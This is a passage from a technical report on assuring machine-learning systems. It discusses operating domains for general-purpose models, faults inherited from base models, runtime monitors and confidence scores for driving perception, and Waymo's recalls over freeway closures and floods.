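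This is an impressive result, but emergency departments may be the easier setting, for the reason Wong and colleagues give. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a stable AUC doesn't mean that one threshold suits every site. Valan and colleagues had to test the model at each site to show that it was portable. A good record at many varied hospitals justifies more confidence at the next one, and perhaps a smaller local test, but some local test is still needed because the next hospital may order blood counts late.

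Local tests are most informative when the model runs silently, so its alerts can't influence what doctors do. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions this way because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They acknowledge that the alerts could have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

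### Models trained before anyone knows their use

A sepsis model has one purpose, but developers train *general-purpose models*, such as large language models, on broad collections of text, images or other data. Customers decide later what to use them for. AMLAS begins with a description of the system and environment in which a model will work, which nobody can provide while developers are training a general-purpose model. Paterson and colleagues say their method mainly concerns conventional components such as image classifiers, rather than generative AI.

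*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes giving general AI systems an ODD, with a separate risk assessment for every intended use. The argument draws on aviation, where authorities approve a particular design against specific requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle for all purposes. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task.

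The driving taxonomies described earlier list roads and weather, so Khlaaf replaces them with five broader categories. The table's illustrative examples concern a language model that summarises patients' notes for hospital doctors.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Adult wards in one hospital |
| Users and agents | People who use, build, check or are described by the system | Doctors who read the summaries, patients in the records |
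| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise | Missing entries in the notes, a confusing screen |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer disproportionate harm | Patients whose notes include a translation |
| Assets | What the organisation must protect | Confidential records |

A team works through the categories to find hazards, then rates each hazard by its severity and probability. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model writes biased text that harms some groups more than others. The severity is "critical" and the likelihood is "occasional", meaning a probability between 0.001 and 0.1.

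That range spans a factor of 100. Khlaaf leaves open how to determine the likelihood, arguing that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. This gap is the proposal's main weakness as a source of requirements. In the aircraft braking example, the failure target could be converted into a miss rate per image because every step had a number. The categories also lack the units that make a driving ODD testable. "Human health" is much harder to check than 10 mm of rain an hour, so a hospital would have to write its own limits, for example on the length and language of the notes.

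The main alternatives to Khlaaf's approach are methods that examine a model without reference to a particular use. One is *alignment*, which aims to make AI systems follow human values and intentions. Khlaaf classes it as a kind of system requirement and objects that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm. Another is *red teaming*, in which people probe a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf regards most red teaming as stress testing, which is useful for finding unknown failures but cannot replace a risk assessment.

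Testing a model independently of its use has an advantage that the proposal understates. Many faults are common to all uses of a model, and its developer has access to training data and parameters that a customer such as a hospital will never see. Having every customer look for these faults separately would be wasteful and often impossible. An ODD is also harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car, because a user can leave it by typing one unexpected question. The work can sensibly be divided so that the developer tests for faults common to all uses and each customer assesses its own use.

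Adapting a general model to one use restores much of what ordinary assurance needs, because a company that has chosen a robot, a factory and a task can write requirements and collect test data. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* proposes screening candidate models for feasibility on the intended machine before adapting them. But adaptation changes the model's parameters, so the developer's tests were run on a slightly different model, and the company has to repeat the tests its safety case depends on.

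### Faults that come with the base model

Transfer learning can carry over faults as well as useful features. Suppose someone tampered with the truck's training data by labeling stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. The car team then continues training the model on clean images without stickers. The loss on these images doesn't penalize the false association, and the model can pass every held-out test because only the person who planted the fault knows to test for it. An accidental fault can survive in the same way, for example if neither the original data nor the new data contain signs in snow. Retraining only the last layers makes this more likely, because the early layers stay unchanged.

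A shared base model also weakens redundancy. If two detectors each miss 1% of signs independently, both miss the same sign once in 10,000 times. If half of each detector's misses come from a fault in their shared base model, both miss the same sign about 50 times in 10,000. Engineers who rely on a second detector as a backup should find out where its parameters came from. Paterson and colleagues' development log is a natural place to record this, along with the original model's known issues and the reasons for choosing it.

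## Is it better to limit and monitor the system than to train for every condition?

Engineers have to name a condition before they can write a requirement for it, collect images of it or test for it, and no list of the conditions on a public road is complete. Developers can instead accept that a detector will fail in some conditions and try to keep anyone from relying on it there. They restrict where the system operates, monitor it for signs that conditions have become unfamiliar, and give it a *fallback*, something safe to do when that happens.

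### The case for limits

Simple arithmetic can strongly favour this approach. Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 40% of signs in dense fog, and 5% of signs stand in such fog. The car then misses 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of all signs because of fog. If a monitor recognises dense fog 95% of the time and the car then pulls over, the figure falls to

0.05 × (1 − 0.95) × 0.40 = 0.1%.

To get the same result through training, the team would have to cut the miss rate in fog from 40% to 2%. Recognising fog is also easier than finding a sign in it.

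Monitoring can help with conditions that nobody listed. A monitor that flags any image unlike the training data could warn a hospital if its machine inverted the colours of its X-rays. Restrictions can also take effect quickly, in response to events that a car could not learn about from training, such as a gas main that has just burst in the next street. Under new Californian rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

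### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

The simplest monitor measures the current conditions and compares them with the limits in the ODD, such as 10 mm of rain an hour. This works only for conditions the car can measure. Rain is fairly easy, visibility is harder, and a lane that a road crew closed ten minutes ago may be harder still. The monitor must also react early, because a car moving at 20 m/s will travel up to 200 metres if it needs ten seconds to find a safe place to stop.

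*Out-of-distribution detection* does not need a list of conditions. In one common method, developers record the network's internal responses to the training images. A monitor then measures how far the network's response to each new image is from the recorded ones, and flags the image as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a chosen limit.

False alarms are a serious problem when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. In 10,000 frames, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A car can't pull over for each of them. Engineers could require several alarms in a row, but the car would react later. Unfamiliar images also aren't necessarily dangerous. A detector may read a sign correctly in front of a strange building and miss one on a street that looks ordinary.

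Instead of stopping, the system could switch to another model, as DeepCert's developers suggest for haze. The car keeps driving, but its safety then also depends on the haze estimate, and the team has to assure both models.

### A confidence score built from the hazards

Many networks can estimate their own uncertainty. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, for example, the system runs the network several times on the same image, each time with different parts switched off at random, and measures how much the outputs vary. This variation doesn't show why an image might be dangerous. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines this measure with causes taken from a hazard analysis. Its example is the object detector in a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian.

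1. Engineers list what the system must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions on which each ability depends.
2. They build a fault tree that links a failure to detect a pedestrian to measurable conditions, including rain, fog, light and speed.
3. They divide each condition into ranges. Fog has five, from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres.
4. They convert the fault tree into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which every event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. They add events for the completeness of the data, the uncertainty of the model and the adequacy of the tests.
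5. As the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions, and the network calculates a confidence score.

The last step uses Bayes' theorem:

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e),

where q is the claim that the detector is reliable and e is what the sensors observe. As an illustration, suppose the tables put reliability at 99% in clear air and 80% in fog, and the sensors indicate a 90% chance of fog. The score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 82%. A planner could slow the car whenever the score falls below a limit.

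Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in the CARLA simulator while a script changed the weather. They report the score but not collision rates, so it remains unknown whether using the score would make a car safer.

The score also depends on some doubtful numbers. Experts supply most of the initial probability tables. When a failure requires two events to coincide, the method multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, which underestimates the chance of failure if fog causes both. It measures data completeness as the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a thousand near-copies of one foggy scene count as much as a thousand different ones.

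The limits can also be learned from data, which introduces another kind of error. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulation runs to learn rules for when the car is inside its ODD, but the rules they published contradict each other. For the same ranges of light, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, while another accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is below a limit, so a car driving at 60 km/h on a dry day is both inside and outside its ODD.

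### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

A monitor can also correct the detector's output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies this to a cruise control that follows the car ahead and keeps to its lane. Suppose the camera networks estimate that the car ahead is 30 metres away, but the true distance for similar past readings ranged from 22 to 34 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 22 metres.

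To learn these ranges, the team drove a simulated car for three hours in CARLA under 20 sets of weather conditions and recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. They used the pairs to train a second network, which turns each estimate into a set of plausible states. A risk function then picks the riskiest of these:

risk = the largest value of wᵢ / (distance of quantity i from its unsafe limit).

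The quantities are the distance to the car ahead, the position in the lane and the heading, and each has a weight wᵢ. Miao and colleagues prove that if the controller would be safe with perfect perception, the corrected car stays safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

The team tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect information, the car was safe in all 54. With the camera networks, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies but collided or left its lane in all 45 with bad weather, which was deliberately extreme. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect information.

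Miao and colleagues trace the other 12 failures to the first condition, because in each one the true state lay outside the predicted set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They accept that any method that learns the set from data will have this problem. The result also depended heavily on the steering controller. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third.

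The second condition suits braking better than steering. Braking hard enough for a car 22 metres ahead is also safe if that car is actually 34 metres ahead, at least when nobody is close behind. But if the car being steered could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the left edge is wrong when the car is actually near the right edge.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has repeatedly had to restrict where its cars drive. It described the first incidents that led to these restrictions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after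 both sets of incidents.

Waymo wrote that the cause was its cars failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software in June so that the cars would recognise these zones better, give them more priority and slow down when they might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June.

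The problem returned in the autumn, with 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department said three cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The following week, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

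The counts before and after the June update, 13 and 11, do not show whether it helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed. Waymo has not said whether the fault lay in a learnt model, in other software or in both, so the case is not evidence about its training. It does show the appeal of a restriction, because keeping cars off freeways stops them entering closed freeway lanes even before a remedy is ready. Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

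Pausing freeway trips caused Waymo moderate disruption. The company had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The same restriction would have disrupted a company that mainly provided airport trips much more.

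### The monitor has an operating context too

A system with limits and monitors still needs to be trained for its operating context. Miao and colleagues had to collect data in fog and rain to train their correction, and they rely on experts to name the conditions that matter most. A team that forgets a condition when training the detector may well leave it out of the monitor's training too.

The detector and the monitor can also fail together. In the fog calculation above, the detector misses 40% of signs whether or not the monitor has recognised the fog. If the monitor mainly overlooks fog at night, when the detector misses 80% of signs, twice as many signs go unnoticed. Low sun can blind both if they share a camera. A separate sensor would help, but the team then has to show that it works in the same conditions.

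Recognising a danger is of little use unless the system also responds safely. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo also recalled its cars because they could slow down for standing water on roads with higher speed limits and then drive into it. One empty car encountered an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph limit, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as interim measures until it had a full remedy.

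Stopping can be dangerous at freeway speeds. A car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) that brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, and its detector has to keep working in the fog throughout. Suppose the car then stands in its lane, visible to drivers behind from only 80 metres away. A driver at the same initial speed who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop, and would hit it. Reaching the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car would have to find the edge of the road in the conditions it is trying to escape.

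A narrow ODD also makes a system less useful. A car that is not allowed to drive in fog loses little usefulness in a city with five foggy days a year, but it will often strand its passengers in a valley where 10% of driving is in fog. Restriction therefore suits conditions that are rare and that the system can detect early and exit safely. A car on a fast road can neither detect sudden fog early nor exit it safely, so the detector needs enough training to keep working in fog at least until the car has stopped somewhere safe.

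### Field data and the next version

Monitoring also provides training data. A car records the frames that its monitor flags and the moments when a person has to intervene. Engineers label these recordings, work out what went wrong, add the relevant ones to the training data and train a new version. After testing the new version, they install it in the fleet and may relax a restriction.

The recordings are a biased sample because they contain the failures that a monitor or a person noticed, and few of the others. A restriction also prevents the team from collecting the data it would need to lift that restriction, since a car that never drives in fog records no data on fog. Waymo avoids this problem by continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift its restrictions only when the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction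 zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Each new version needs its own evidence, because retraining can change behaviour in conditions that the new data do not include. Changes to other software carry the same risk. In 2025 Waymo recalled software that let its cars drive past stopped school buses. The first affected version was released on 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This suggests that an update introduced the fault. Waymo issued another update to fix it in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

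Collecting new evidence for each version takes time. To show with 95% confidence that a new version enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 independent encounters with no entries. If it releases a new version every month, its fleet may not meet that many closures before the next release. Developers can replay recorded encounters in simulation, but they must then show that the simulation is accurate. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes overall than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, but Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make such figures hard to interpret.

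A new detector may also need a new monitor. Miao and colleagues fitted their correction to the errors of two particular networks, so a team that retrained either one would have to collect new pairs of true states and estimates. An out-of-distribution detector that uses the network's internal responses would also need refitting, because retraining changes those responses. With the old threshold, it may raise far more false alarms than before, or hardly any alarms.
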